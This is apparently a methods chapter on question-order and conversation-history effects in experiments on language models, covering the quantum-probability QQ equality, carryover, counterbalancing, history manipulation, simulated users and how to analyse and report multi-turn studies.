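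Chance alone could produce a gap of about five percentage points in samples of this size, so such a close match in one poll is partly luck. *Context Effects Produced by Question Orders Reveal Quantum Nature of Human Judgments* (Wang, Solloway and colleagues, 2014) tested the equality on 72 datasets and found that human answers came close to it. According to Inside Science, 66 were Pew Research Center surveys, four were Gallup polls and two were the team's own experiments.

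The prediction comes from a model that uses the probability rules of quantum physics without assuming that anything quantum happens in the brain. It represents a person's opinion as an arrow of length 1. Each question has a yes axis and a no axis at right angles. The probability of yes is the squared cosine of the angle between the arrow and the yes axis, and giving an answer turns the arrow onto the axis for that answer.

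In Wang and Busemeyer's simplified example, the arrow starts 33° from the yes axis for Clinton and 12° from the yes axis for Gore, so the probability of a yes is 70% for Clinton and 96% for Gore if asked first. The two yes axes are 45° apart. After any first answer, the arrow is at 45° to both axes of the other question, so the second answer is yes half the time. The second answer also differs from the first half the time in either order, because the angle between the two yes axes is the same in both directions. The chance that the answers differ is still the same in both orders when the model has more dimensions.

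The equality holds only if nothing but the first answer comes between the two questions. A 1999 Gallup poll asked whether the baseball players Pete Rose and Shoeless Joe Jackson should be eligible for the Hall of Fame, and explained before each question why that player was ineligible. People gave different answers to the two questions 34% of the time when Rose came first and 19% of the time when Jackson came first. Wang and Busemeyer argue that the equality should fail here because people learned something new between the two answers. An experimenter who puts a reminder or background text between two questions to a model should expect the same problem.

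### Copying also passes the test

*Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (Kang, 2026) proves that a much simpler process satisfies the equality exactly. In one example of this process, a person says yes to question A 70% of the time and to question B 50% of the time when each is asked first. On the second question, they repeat their first answer 40% of the time and otherwise answer as if the question had been asked first.

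When B comes second, the probability of a yes to B is 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.58. When A comes second, the probability of a yes to A is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.62. The order effects are therefore +8 percentage points for B and −8 for A.

The two answers can differ only if the person doesn't copy, which happens 60% of the time. The answers are then independent and differ with probability 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.5, so the overall probability of different answers is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. Neither factor depends on the question order, so q is zero.

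A person who sometimes copies their first answer can also fail the test. If they repeat a yes 60% of the time but a no only 20%, their two answers differ with probability 0.26 when A comes first and 0.34 when B comes first. So passing the test doesn't show that a quantum-like process produced the answers, and failing it doesn't rule out copying.

Copying would fit the Clinton and Gore figures fairly well, but not those from two other polls. Clinton's and Gore's first-position ratings were 18 points apart, so a 40% chance of copying would move each rating by about seven points. This kind of copying always pulls the two percentages towards each other. Among people who answered both questions in a 1995 Gallup poll, however, Newt Gingrich's honesty rating fell from 48% to 41% when the question about him came second, while Bob Dole's rose from 69% to 71%, so the gap grew. In a 1996 poll, people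 said how many white people dislike black people and how many black people dislike white people. The share who answered "many" or "almost all" rose by ten points or more on each question when it came second. Both polls still came close to satisfying the equality.

Kang notes that Wang and colleagues had already tested a copying model on human data. The model predicts that order effects grow in proportion to the gap between the two questions, but the correlation between the two was only 0.04. *Classic-Probability Accounts Of Mirrored (Quantum-Like) Order Effects In Human Judgments* responds by proposing a class of models in which people sometimes repeat their choice, so the explanation of the human result is still disputed.

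The original quantum model also does not handle memory well. If someone answers A and then B, the second answer can turn the arrow away from A's axis, so asking A again may get a different answer. But people can often remember their first answer and repeat it. *Incorporating episodic memory into quantum models of judgment and decision* (Busemeyer, Ozawa and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares versions that can keep a record of earlier answers. A language model has its earlier answers word for word in its context, so any theory of its order effects needs to allow for the model copying them.

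### Reading both orders from one model

With a language model, an experimenter can run both orders from the same starting state. They can also write in either answer to the first question and read the probability of each answer to the second. That takes six readings for a pair of questions. These are the readings that the 40% copier in the example would give:

| Question | Probability of yes |
|---|---|
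| A, asked first | 70% |
| B, after yes to A | 70% |
| B, after no to A | 30% |
| B, asked first | 50% |
| A, after yes to B | 82% |
| A, after no to B | 42% |

To find how often the answers differ, the experimenter weights each branch by the probability of its first answer. With A first, this gives 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.30. With B first, it gives 0.5 × 0.18 + 0.5 × 0.42 = 0.30. The weighting matters because the model would almost never give some of the forced answers. A branch the model takes once in a thousand conversations has almost no influence on q.

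The separate branches contain more information than q. In the table, changing the first answer from no to yes raises the probability of a second yes by 40 points in both orders, which equals the copying rate. The readings also rule out the simplest quantum model, which has two dimensions. That model requires the chance of switching to the other answer to be the same in all four branches, but here it is 30%, 30%, 18% and 42%.

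A survey can't isolate the effect of the first answer as cleanly as the model's two branches, which are identical except for that answer. In the Gallup poll, 92% of the people who first said yes to Clinton then said yes to Gore, compared with 38% of those who first said no. But these two groups differed before they heard either question. Much of the gap is presumably political, since people who trusted one Democrat probably tended to trust the other.

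The readings also have no sampling error, whereas a survey needs hundreds of people in each order to estimate q to within a few points.

### When the model is almost certain

Kang used this method on Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, an open-weight model with about four billion parameters. Kang tested 18 pairs of questions. Ten came from old surveys, three were copies of survey questions with the names changed, and five were new, such as a pair about whether each of two job candidates should get an interview. For the 13 pairs based on surveys, the model answered A or B, and Kang ran each pair twice with the meanings of the letters swapped.

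Kang classed a pair as saturated if more than half of its readings gave one answer a probability above 99%. Of the 18 pairs, 17 were saturated. Kang then told the model to answer as an average American survey respondent would have in the year of the original survey. This was possible for eight pairs, and seven of them were saturated under this instruction.

These figures don't seem to come from a faulty measurement. For two of the pairs, Kang also sampled 200 conversations in each order, and the results agreed with the probabilities. Kang first ran these samples in batches of 64, but later found that large batches distorted the output on a later version of the software. Kang then repeated the checks one conversation at a time and reached the same conclusions.

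When a model is nearly certain of its answers, satisfying the equality doesn't show how its first answer affects its second. Suppose a model would say yes to both A and B with a probability of 100%. Its answers never differ, so q is zero whether it copies its first answer never, 40% of the time or always.

If an earlier question instead flips one of these certain answers, q can change from zero to 1 or −1. Suppose the model always says no to A, and says no to B when B comes first but yes when B comes second. The two answers then always differ when A comes first and always match when B does. Many kinds of process could cause such a flip, and the size of q doesn't help us tell them apart.

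Kang counted a pair as passing if q was within 0.02 of zero. Under direct questioning, five pairs passed and 13 failed. One of the passing pairs had large order effects. In one order, the model said yes to both questions 39% of the time and no to both otherwise, while in the other order it always said no to both. The pair still passed because the two answers never differed in either order.

The answer letters also had a large effect. Swapping them reversed the pass/fail verdict for four of the 13 pairs. On a 1997 pair about two American politicians, apparently Clinton and Gore, q was −0.56 with one assignment of letters and +0.92 with the other. The average, +0.18, is far from both. When a model is nearly certain of its answers, even a change of letters can flip some of them completely. Averaging over both assignments is still better than using one, but researchers should also report the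 separate results.

Telling the model to answer as a survey respondent changed many results without making its answers less certain. For one pair of questions, q went from −0.01 to −1.00, the most extreme value possible. Armstrong's experiments with forced first answers had also shown that this model is sensitive to its system prompt.

Kang also compared the absolute value of q with the sum of the absolute values of the two order effects. If the first is larger, the order has changed the relationship between the answers by more than the shifts in the separate answers can account for. Researchers call this contextuality, and some treat it as a sign that the ordinary influence of one answer on the next doesn't fully explain the result. No pair clearly met this standard, although a few were too close to call. Saturation makes close calls likely, because flipping one certain answer adds 1 to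 both quantities.

Kang tested only one small model, so other models may be less certain. But Armstrong's much larger set of models also gave many near-certain answers, so the problem is probably common.

To find out only whether the first answer affects the second, the experimenter can compare the log-odds in the two branches, as Armstrong did. This doesn't help with the equality, which concerns probabilities.

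For comparisons with human surveys, Kang suggests combining several personas or models. When 70% of people say yes in a survey, many of them may be certain of their answer, and the spread comes largely from differences between people. Drawing 1,000 answers from one model doesn't recreate those differences. Mixing models can hide individual failures, because one model with a q of +0.3 and another with a q of −0.3 would together pass the test, so the results also need to include the individual values.

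### Order in longer questionnaires

Most questionnaires have more than two questions, and the number of possible orders soon becomes too large to test. In *CAPE*, Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues (2025) gave language models a 120-item personality test in a single conversation, so earlier answers stayed in the context for later questions. For each statement, such as "You love to daydream", the model chose one of five options from "very accurate" to "very inaccurate". They averaged the answers into scores for five traits, including extraversion and agreeableness.

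The researchers compared a random order, an order that grouped the questions by trait, and one that rotated through the traits. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo had stable scores in all three, while the scores of Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B changed considerably, especially when the questions were grouped by trait. Random variation probably doesn't explain those changes, because Gemini and Llama gave identical answers when the researchers ran the test three times without changing anything.

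The stable scores of the GPT models are harder to interpret. Each trait score is an average over many questions, so individual answers may have changed in opposite directions and cancelled out. All these models are now old, so the results may not apply to current ones.

Another experiment suggests why the models differed. Sandhan and colleagues replaced every earlier answer in the context with the middle option, "neither accurate nor inaccurate", which the models normally chose only two or three times in the whole test. The GPT models then chose it 30 to 35 times, while Gemini and Llama chose it every time. Gemini and Llama were also the most sensitive to question order, as we would expect if order has its effect through earlier answers, although four models are too few to establish the link.

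An experiment on housing shows how question order can change a study's conclusion. In *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?*, Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared eight open-weight models with 843 Americans surveyed about affordable housing. Each person rated their support, from 1 to 4, for a project an eighth of a mile from their home and for one two miles away. The nearby project came first in half of the model runs and second in the other half, and the survey also randomised the order for people. In each run, the prompt told the model which party its character supported and whether the character rented or owned their home.

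The researchers wanted to know how much more the nearby location reduced support among owners than among renters. In the human survey, the difference was −0.285 points. Qwen 2.5 14B came closest, with −0.242, but its estimate differed by 0.367 between the two question orders. Since each order had the same number of runs, −0.242 must be the average of about −0.06 and −0.43, neither of which is close to the human figure.

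| Source | Change in the owner–renter difference between orders (size only) |
|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.367 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.367 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.163 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.100 |
| People | 0.036 |

The changes in the four models were statistically significant, and the change in people was indistinguishable from zero.

Order had an even larger effect on a simpler measure, the overall difference in support between the nearby and distant projects. For Qwen 2.5 7B, this difference averaged only 0.03 across the two orders, but it changed by 0.90 between them, so it must have been about +0.48 in one and −0.42 in the other. This could happen if the model's support always rose, or always fell, by about 0.45 points from the first project to the second, whichever project came first. The average would then be a fair estimate of the effect of distance, but it wouldn't show the position effect,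 which would be many times larger.

Cai and colleagues point out that they did not directly test whether models are more sensitive to question order than people. A significant change in a model and a non-significant one in people, as in the table, don't show that the two differ. The 95% confidence interval for people extended about 0.2 points either side of the estimate, so the survey could have missed a change as large as Gemma's or Mistral's. The changes in Qwen 2.5 14B and Llama were larger, which makes a real difference from people more plausible for those two models.

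## Designing studies with more than one turn

A researcher with 20 questions for a language model can ask them all in one conversation or start a new conversation for each. In a single conversation, every answer after the first also depends on the earlier questions and answers, so the two designs can give different results. The right choice depends on what the study is about.

If the sequence of questions is only a nuisance, each question should have a fresh context. This applies to most tests of knowledge and most comparisons of two prompts, including the experiment with the dog's hint. PsychScanner's *Memory Types*, a guide to software for running psychology experiments on models, recommends fresh conversations for standard questionnaires. It recommends a continuous conversation when the model has to learn something before being tested on it, or when it gets feedback after each answer.

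If a study is about the sequence of turns, the experimenter has to keep that sequence and vary it. In one experiment from *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?* (Cai, Duan and colleagues, 2023), ChatGPT read sentences such as "The man accepted the post in the accountancy firm" and later named something it associated with "post", which can also mean mail. Across 39 ambiguous words, its associations matched the less common meaning 53% of the time after a sentence that used the word in that sense, compared with 38% after a sentence with a synonym, such as "job", and 33% after no sentence. Asking about each word in a fresh context would have removed the effect the researchers were studying.

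A study that compares a model with people should give both the test in the same way. In Gui and Toubia's survey, people judged 40 products in a row, while the model saw each product in a fresh context. A closer match would give the model the same 40 products in one conversation, with its earlier answers kept in context.

A researcher who is unsure which design to use can run both. The fresh contexts give the effect without carryover, and the difference between the two sets of results measures the carryover.

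### How much the choice changes the results

Some early studies of chatbots compared models that had been tested with different designs. Cai and colleagues ran 12 language experiments on ChatGPT and on Vicuna, an open-weight model with 13 billion weights. ChatGPT answered many questions in each session, because sessions were sometimes difficult to get, while Vicuna answered only one. ChatGPT's results resembled people's in ten of the experiments and Vicuna's in seven. The researchers attributed this difference to the models' size and training, but the difference in session length could explain some of it.

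Duan, Li and Cai (2024) ran one of these experiments both ways in *MacBehaviour*. Models completed sentences about people with invented names, such as "Although Pelcra was sick". English speakers tend to use "she" for names like Pelcra, which end in a vowel, and "he" for names like Pelcrad. The table shows how often the models used a feminine pronoun.

| Model | Design | Names like Pelcra | Names like Pelcrad | Difference |
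|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Many sentences per conversation | 64% | 34% | 30 points |
| GPT-3.5 | One sentence per conversation | 68% | 8% | 60 points |
| Llama 2 7B | Many sentences per conversation | 38% | 11% | 27 points |
| Llama 2 7B | One sentence per conversation | 63% | 12% | 51 points |
| Vicuna 13B | Many sentences per conversation | 42% | 21% | 21 points |
| Vicuna 13B | One sentence per conversation | 36% | 7% | 29 points |

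The difference was larger with fresh contexts in all three models. Each long conversation contained both kinds of name, so the pronouns a model had already written may have influenced later ones and reduced the difference. But the instructions came only once, at the start, in the long conversations and with every sentence in the short ones, so earlier turns may explain only part of the change.

A larger study, *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026), tested whether models' stated intentions match their behaviour. It gave 11 models a questionnaire about their intentions and then a test of the behaviour in question. For sycophancy, the test was a version of Asch's experiment. The questionnaire and the test were sometimes in the same conversation and sometimes in separate ones. Each model went through about 54 set-ups, which combined different temperatures,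 seeds, system prompts and versions of the questionnaire. The researchers calculated the correlation between what a model reported and what it did.

| Behaviour | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty about its confidence | +0.67 | +0.53 |
| Sycophancy | +0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk-taking in a card game | +0.22 | +0.12 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 |

Only the drops for honesty and sycophancy were statistically significant. The models' answers to the sycophancy questionnaire were fairly similar in both designs, with a correlation of 0.59, but their behaviour in one design was unrelated to their behaviour in the other (−0.02). Their behaviour apparently depended on whether the questionnaire was in the context. A company that wants to predict how its chatbot will treat customers should therefore test behaviour in a separate conversation from the questionnaire,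 because conversations with customers won't include one.

The correlation of −0.07 is compatible with the models having a stable level of sycophancy, because a correlation depends on differences between set-ups. A model that gave in to the group equally often in all 54 set-ups would have a very stable tendency, but its behaviour couldn't correlate with anything. Kocielnik and colleagues also had the models play 30 different characters, which raised the correlation for sycophancy in separate conversations only to +0.09 and lowered the one for honesty to +0.38.

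Earlier answers can also change the shape of a result. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, asked models to rate how it would feel to win or lose amounts between £0.20 and £12, on a scale from −50 to +50. They fitted curves in which the strength of the rating is proportional to the amount raised to a power ρ. If ρ is 1, ten times as much money gets ten times the rating. If ρ is close to zero, the amount hardly matters. Two models, GPT-5 nano and Kimi K2.5, rated the amounts in three ways:

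| How the model rated the amounts | ρ | Rating for £10 compared with £1 |
|---|---|---|
| Each in a fresh context | 0.16 to 0.20 | 1.4 to 1.6 times as strong |
| One at a time, with its earlier ratings shown | 0.34 to 0.56 | 2.2 to 3.6 times |
| All in one prompt | 0.87 to 0.98 | 7.4 to 9.5 times |

A researcher who used only fresh contexts would conclude that the models hardly distinguish £1 from £10, while one who used only the full list would conclude that the ratings are almost proportional to the money. The list also changed the format of the reply, which could by itself lead a model to spread its ratings out. The middle row is better evidence that earlier ratings affect later ones, because the model still gave one rating at a time. That condition is also the most similar to experiments in which people rate one amount after another. But Marks and Vollberg put the earlier ratings inside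 each new message instead of keeping them as separate turns, so the effect in an ordinary conversation may differ.

Some findings hold in both designs. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave 56 models tests of personality and attitudes to risk. Many questionnaires mix statements such as "I worry about things" with reversed ones such as "I keep my cool". A model that tends to agree with everything will look very consistent on a questionnaire without reversed statements, and inconsistent on one where half are reversed. Across 29 questionnaires and tasks, the correlation between the share of reversed items and the consistency of answers was −0.95 for models and −0.41 for people.

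The main experiment used fresh contexts. Meyer and colleagues then repeated it with open-weight models under other conditions, including some in which the earlier items stayed in the context. In another condition, they used the real answer histories of 1,507 people. At each item, the context contained one person's answers so far, and the researchers recorded the model's probabilities for the next answer. Across all ten conditions, the correlation stayed between −0.83 and −0.95. Individual answers may still have changed, because this correlation describes a pattern across whole questionnaires.

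Human histories also allow tasks in which each decision depends on earlier ones. But these histories can contain choices the model would never have made, so the results show how the model continues someone else's record.

### Choosing the orders

With four conditions, there are 24 possible orders. A model can go through all of them from the same starting state, which no person can do. If the experimenter supplies the earlier answers, many of the orders share their opening turns, so the whole set requires only 64 different contexts. Four of these have no earlier condition, 12 have one, 24 have two and 24 have three. If the model writes its own answers, the experimenter has to run each order many times, because different answers lead to different contexts.

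When 24 orders are too many, four can be enough to balance the design:

| Conversation | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | D | C |
| 2 | B | C | A | D |
| 3 | C | D | B | A |
| 4 | D | A | C | B |

Each condition appears once in every position and comes directly before every other condition once. For example, A comes directly before B in conversation 1, D in conversation 2 and C in conversation 4.

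This square averages carryover but doesn't remove it. Suppose condition A raises the log-odds of the next answer by 0.8, and the other conditions have no carryover. B, C and D each come directly after A in one conversation out of four, so their averages are 0.2 too high. A never follows itself, so its average is correct, and every comparison between A and another condition is wrong by 0.2. If the effect of A lasts until the end of the conversation, the error doubles to 0.4, because B, C and D each come somewhere after A in two of the four conversations. Repeating the same four orders wouldn't reduce this error.

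The square also can't separate the effect of following A from the effect of position. B comes directly after A only once, and that is also the only time B is in position 2. In the full set of 24 orders, B comes directly after A six times, twice in each of positions 2, 3 and 4, so the experimenter can estimate the two effects separately.

Testing each of the four conditions in its own fresh context is a simpler way to measure their effects without carryover. The Latin square is useful when the conditions have to share a conversation, for example because the study compares the model with people who went through all four.

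A long questionnaire has too many possible question orders for either method, so each conversation can use a different random order, with the same set of orders in every condition.

### Changing the history

An experimenter can also keep the last question the same and change what comes before it. Each change answers a different question about the history:

| What the model reads before the last question | What a comparison with the full history measures |
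|---|---|
| Nothing | The effect of all the earlier text |
| The same exchanges in a random order | The effect of their order |
| The user's messages, with a short placeholder for each reply | The effect of the replies' content and length |
| The user's messages, with unrelated text of the same length for each reply | The effect of the replies' content |
| The user's messages, with a one-sentence summary of each reply | The effect of the details in the replies |

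*Context Curves Behavior* (Laxman, 2026) compared intact, absent and scrambled histories. Its results are hard to interpret because the scoring method and the amount of history both changed between the two halves of the study, but the design is useful. If the scrambled history gives the same result as the intact one, the order of the turns probably doesn't matter. Scrambling should keep each reply with its question. Otherwise the model reads answers to the wrong questions, which is a much bigger change than reordering the turns.

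Removing the whole history can change the question. *The Prompt Is Not the Query* (2026) describes how users spread one request over several messages, beginning with something like "Help me choose a light laptop for travel." If the last message is "Which has the best battery?", a model given only this message lacks the context that the question is about laptops. A worse answer would then reflect the missing information. The experimenter can avoid this by rewriting the last message to be complete by itself and using that version in every condition.

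Huang and colleagues tested how shortening the history of real chats affects a model's next response. They used four models, including GPT-5.2, and had GPT-5 judge which of two responses was better. Replacing each earlier reply with a one-sentence summary often gave better responses than keeping the full text. Keeping only the user's messages gave slightly worse responses, and removing the whole history gave much worse ones. But the earlier replies in these chats came from other chatbots. When each model wrote its own replies and the researchers then removed them, the responses were often about as good as with the full history. The result can therefore depend on whether the earlier replies are the model's own, so researchers should report which model wrote them.

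The researchers also examined cases in which GPT-5.2 seemed to repeat a mistake from an earlier reply or follow an old instruction. In 96 of these cases, they replaced every earlier reply with unrelated text of the same length, and none of the problems came back. This makes length an unlikely cause, but the evidence is weaker than it seems, because a response can hardly repeat a mistake from text that has been removed. Some of the problems might also have disappeared if the researchers had rerun the original conversations unchanged.

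Unrelated text isn't always a neutral control. In one case, GPT-5.2 apologised for the "unrelated garbage text" in its earlier replies. A safer control is a complete exchange on another topic, in which the replies fit the user's messages.

To keep the history the same, an experimenter can branch every condition from one saved opening. Differences between the branches then can't come from the history. For company models that encrypt their reasoning, branching is also easier than editing earlier messages, because those messages stay unchanged and the reasoning remains valid. As with questions, many openings with a few branches each are usually better than one opening with 100 branches.

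### Scripted and responsive users

In a conversation, a change to one reply can also affect what the user writes next. Suppose an experimenter wants to know how a mistake in the model's first reply affects its final answer. A real user may notice the mistake and correct it, and the correction may help the model.

With a fixed script, the user's later messages are the same whether or not the model's first reply contains a mistake, so the experiment measures only the mistake's direct effect on the model's later replies. A responsive user, usually played by a second language model, can react to the mistake, so the experiment measures its total effect, including any that comes through the user's messages.

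The table gives invented percentages of correct final answers. Its columns show which conversation the user's later messages came from.

| First reply | Messages from a conversation without the mistake | Messages from a conversation with the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Without the mistake | 80% | 74% |
| With the mistake | 50% | 65% |

Write Y(*r*, *m*) for the share of correct answers when the first reply is *r* and the user's later messages are *m*. Let *m*₀ be the messages that follow a correct reply and *m*₁ the messages that follow a mistake. Then

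total effect = Y(mistake, *m*₁) − Y(correct, *m*₀) = 65 − 80 = −15 points

direct effect = Y(mistake, *m*₀) − Y(correct, *m*₀) = 50 − 80 = −30 points.

The mistake lowers the score by 30 points if the user carries on as if nothing had happened, and the user's corrections recover half of that loss. The direct effect also depends on the script. With the user's messages from the conversation that contained the mistake, it is only 65 − 74 = −9 points, partly because the score after a correct reply falls when the user complains about a mistake the model didn't make. Researchers should therefore say which conversation a script came from and, if possible, test both scripts.

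Li and colleagues used both kinds of user. In their original conversations, a simulated user read the model's reply before choosing what to reveal next. The replays with "Acknowledged" reused that user's messages as a fixed script. The small improvement in those replays is therefore a direct effect, and doesn't show that a chatbot would do better if it really answered "Acknowledged" to everything.

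A script is better for finding out how a model responds to a particular text. A simulated user that responds to the model is better for predicting what will happen in practice, if it behaves like the real users, but it adds noise because its messages vary from run to run. It should have the same instructions in every condition and no information about which condition it is in.

For simple tasks, a compromise is to write rules for the user's messages, such as "if the reply asks about the budget, give the budget, and otherwise send the next message on the list". The messages can then depend on the model's replies without adding random variation.

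### A worked study: the dog's record

Guo and colleagues showed that a dog's opinion can change a model's answer. A researcher might next ask whether that opinion has less effect after the dog has been wrong. This study would need more than one turn, because the dog's record is part of the earlier conversation. The results in this example are invented.

The user begins with an easy multiple-choice question and adds, "My dog thinks the answer is (A)." The model answers (A), and the user confirms, "The answer was (A)." Then the user asks a harder question, either alone or with the line "My dog thinks the answer is (D)." In the version where the dog has a bad record, the first hint is (C) instead of (A). The rest of the opening exchange is the same.

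If the model followed the dog's wrong hint in the opening question, its context would contain its own mistake as well as the dog's. The researcher therefore tests many easy questions and keeps those the model answers correctly at least 99% of the time with either hint. The correct reply can then go into both versions. It is on-policy, because the model would almost always have written it, and the user's next message makes sense after it.

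The hint on the harder question always names a wrong option whose letter the opening exchange hasn't mentioned. Otherwise, the model might choose or avoid that letter because it has already seen it. The letters rotate across questions so that each one is used in each role equally often.

Two more histories help to interpret the results. One has no earlier exchange. In the other, the user asks the same opening question but says only that the dog is asleep under the desk. Each harder question has a plain and a hinted version, and each version is asked after each of the four histories, so each question has eight contexts.

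The researcher uses 80 harder questions, each with its own opening question. The user's lines have 20 wordings, each used for four questions, and a question keeps the same wording in all eight of its contexts. If the model answers with a single letter and its probabilities are available, the study takes 640 readings, one for each question in each context. If the model reasons before it answers, replacing each reading with 100 runs would bring the total to 64,000 runs.

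These are the average log-odds of the option that the dog suggests:

| Earlier conversation | Without the hint | With the hint | Effect of the hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1.4 | +1.0 | 2.4 |
| Dog asleep | −1.4 | +0.8 | 2.2 |
| Dog was right | −1.3 | +1.3 | 2.6 |
| Dog was wrong | −1.5 | −0.1 | 1.4 |

The hint's effect is 2.6 after the dog was right and 1.4 after it was wrong, a difference of −1.2. In a typical case, the hint raises the probability of the suggested option from 21% to 79% if the dog was right, but only from 18% to 48% if it was wrong. Compared with a sleeping dog, a dog that was right increases the hint's effect by 0.4 and one that was wrong reduces it by 0.8.

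The researcher needs the column without the hint because the earlier conversation could change the answer even if the dog says nothing about the harder question. For each question *i*, the main measure subtracts that change:

Dᵢ = (hinted − plain, after the dog was wrong) − (hinted − plain, after the dog was right).

The next step, as in Helm and Priebe's test, is to average within each wording. Averaging over the four questions here leaves 20 numbers. Suppose they have a mean of −1.2 and a standard deviation of 0.9. The standard error is 0.9/√20 = 0.20, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about −1.6 to −0.8.

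Before the main experiment, the researcher should check that the model can use the history. After each version of the opening, the researcher can ask in a separate branch, "Was my dog right?" If the model often gets this wrong, a null result would be weak evidence about how the dog's record affects its answers. Running the sleeping-dog condition twice gives an A/A test. The researcher should also choose the main comparison in advance, since eight averages allow many others.

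*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) is a good template for studies that can only score each answer as right or wrong. Three models worked on 48 maths problems whose details arrived over several turns. At every turn, each model answered both with the conversation's history and from a fresh start. The researchers took five samples and tried two rewordings, but put only one main reply into the later history, so the conversation didn't branch with each extra sample. They chose the problems without using any model's output.

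They compared the final answers with McNemar's test, which uses only the problems where the two designs disagree. Suppose ten problems are right only from a fresh start and two are right only with the history. If the history made no difference, each of these 12 disagreements would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as ten to two would then have a probability of 3.9%. To compute confidence intervals, they resampled whole problems, keeping all the answers to each problem together.

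The dog study could also measure how long the dog's reputation affects the model's answers. From each saved opening, the researcher would make branches with zero, five or 20 unrelated exchanges before the harder question. If a good and a bad record still lead to different answers after 20 exchanges, changing the subject is a poor way to remove carryover.

### Why more turns are not more participants

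The researcher might prefer a longer conversation in which the dog comments on ten questions. Forty such conversations would give 400 answers, but answers from the same conversation would not be independent, because each one stays in the context and can influence later ones.

When Marks and Vollberg kept each model's earlier ratings in its context, the results varied widely between simulated participants run on the same model. Some participants' ratings rose almost in proportion to the money, while others' jumped close to the maximum for even small amounts. Dozens of ratings from one of these conversations could therefore form a smooth curve that misrepresents what the model usually does.

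If each conversation has *m* answers, and any two of them have a correlation of *r*, the variance of the overall average is

1 + (*m* − 1)*r*

times what it would be with independent answers. With ten answers per conversation and a correlation of 0.3, this is 3.7, so the 400 answers are worth about 108 independent ones. Doubling the length of the conversations would raise this only to about 119. Doubling their number would raise it to 216, for the same number of answers.

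This calculation applies when each conversation stays in one condition. If the conditions alternate within a conversation, stable differences between conversations cancel, as they did with List's card dealers, but the effect of each condition can carry over into the next.

The safest analysis reduces each conversation to one number before comparing conditions. Li and colleagues did this when they replaced one reply at a time. Averaging within each conversation gave a mean improvement of 14.8 points. Giving every replacement equal weight, which counts longer conversations more, gave 11.0. Duan and colleagues instead used a statistical model with a separate term for each conversation. That also works, but a simple version assumes that any two answers in a conversation are equally related, when neighbouring ones may be more alike.

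Answers at different positions may also measure different things. The dog's hint on the first question tests how the model responds to an unknown dog, and the hint on the tenth tests how it responds to a dog that has already made nine guesses. Averaging all ten answers would hide any change between positions, so the results should appear separately for each position.

### What to report

Readers can't tell from a description such as "we asked the model 40 questions" what was in its context. A report on a study with several turns should include:

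- the complete text of at least one conversation per condition, including the system prompt, and preferably a file with every request;
- how much of the history the model received. PsychScanner's software can drop or summarise older messages to save money, and an experimenter who keeps only the last ten removes the earliest questions from the context partway through;
- who wrote the earlier replies, and whether the model's hidden reasoning stayed in the context;
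- whether the user's messages came from a script, a set of rules or another model, with that model's instructions and settings;
- the orders used, and the results for each order and position as well as the averages;
- the number of conversations, openings, questions and wordings, and which of these the analysis treated as independent;
- the number of refusals, invalid answers and unfinished conversations in each condition.

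Unfinished conversations can bias a comparison. Cai and colleagues replaced any ChatGPT session that ended early. This is harmless if sessions fail at random, but if one condition produces longer replies and fails more often, replacing the failed sessions will over-represent conversations with short replies. Reporting the failures for each condition lets readers judge whether this could explain the result.
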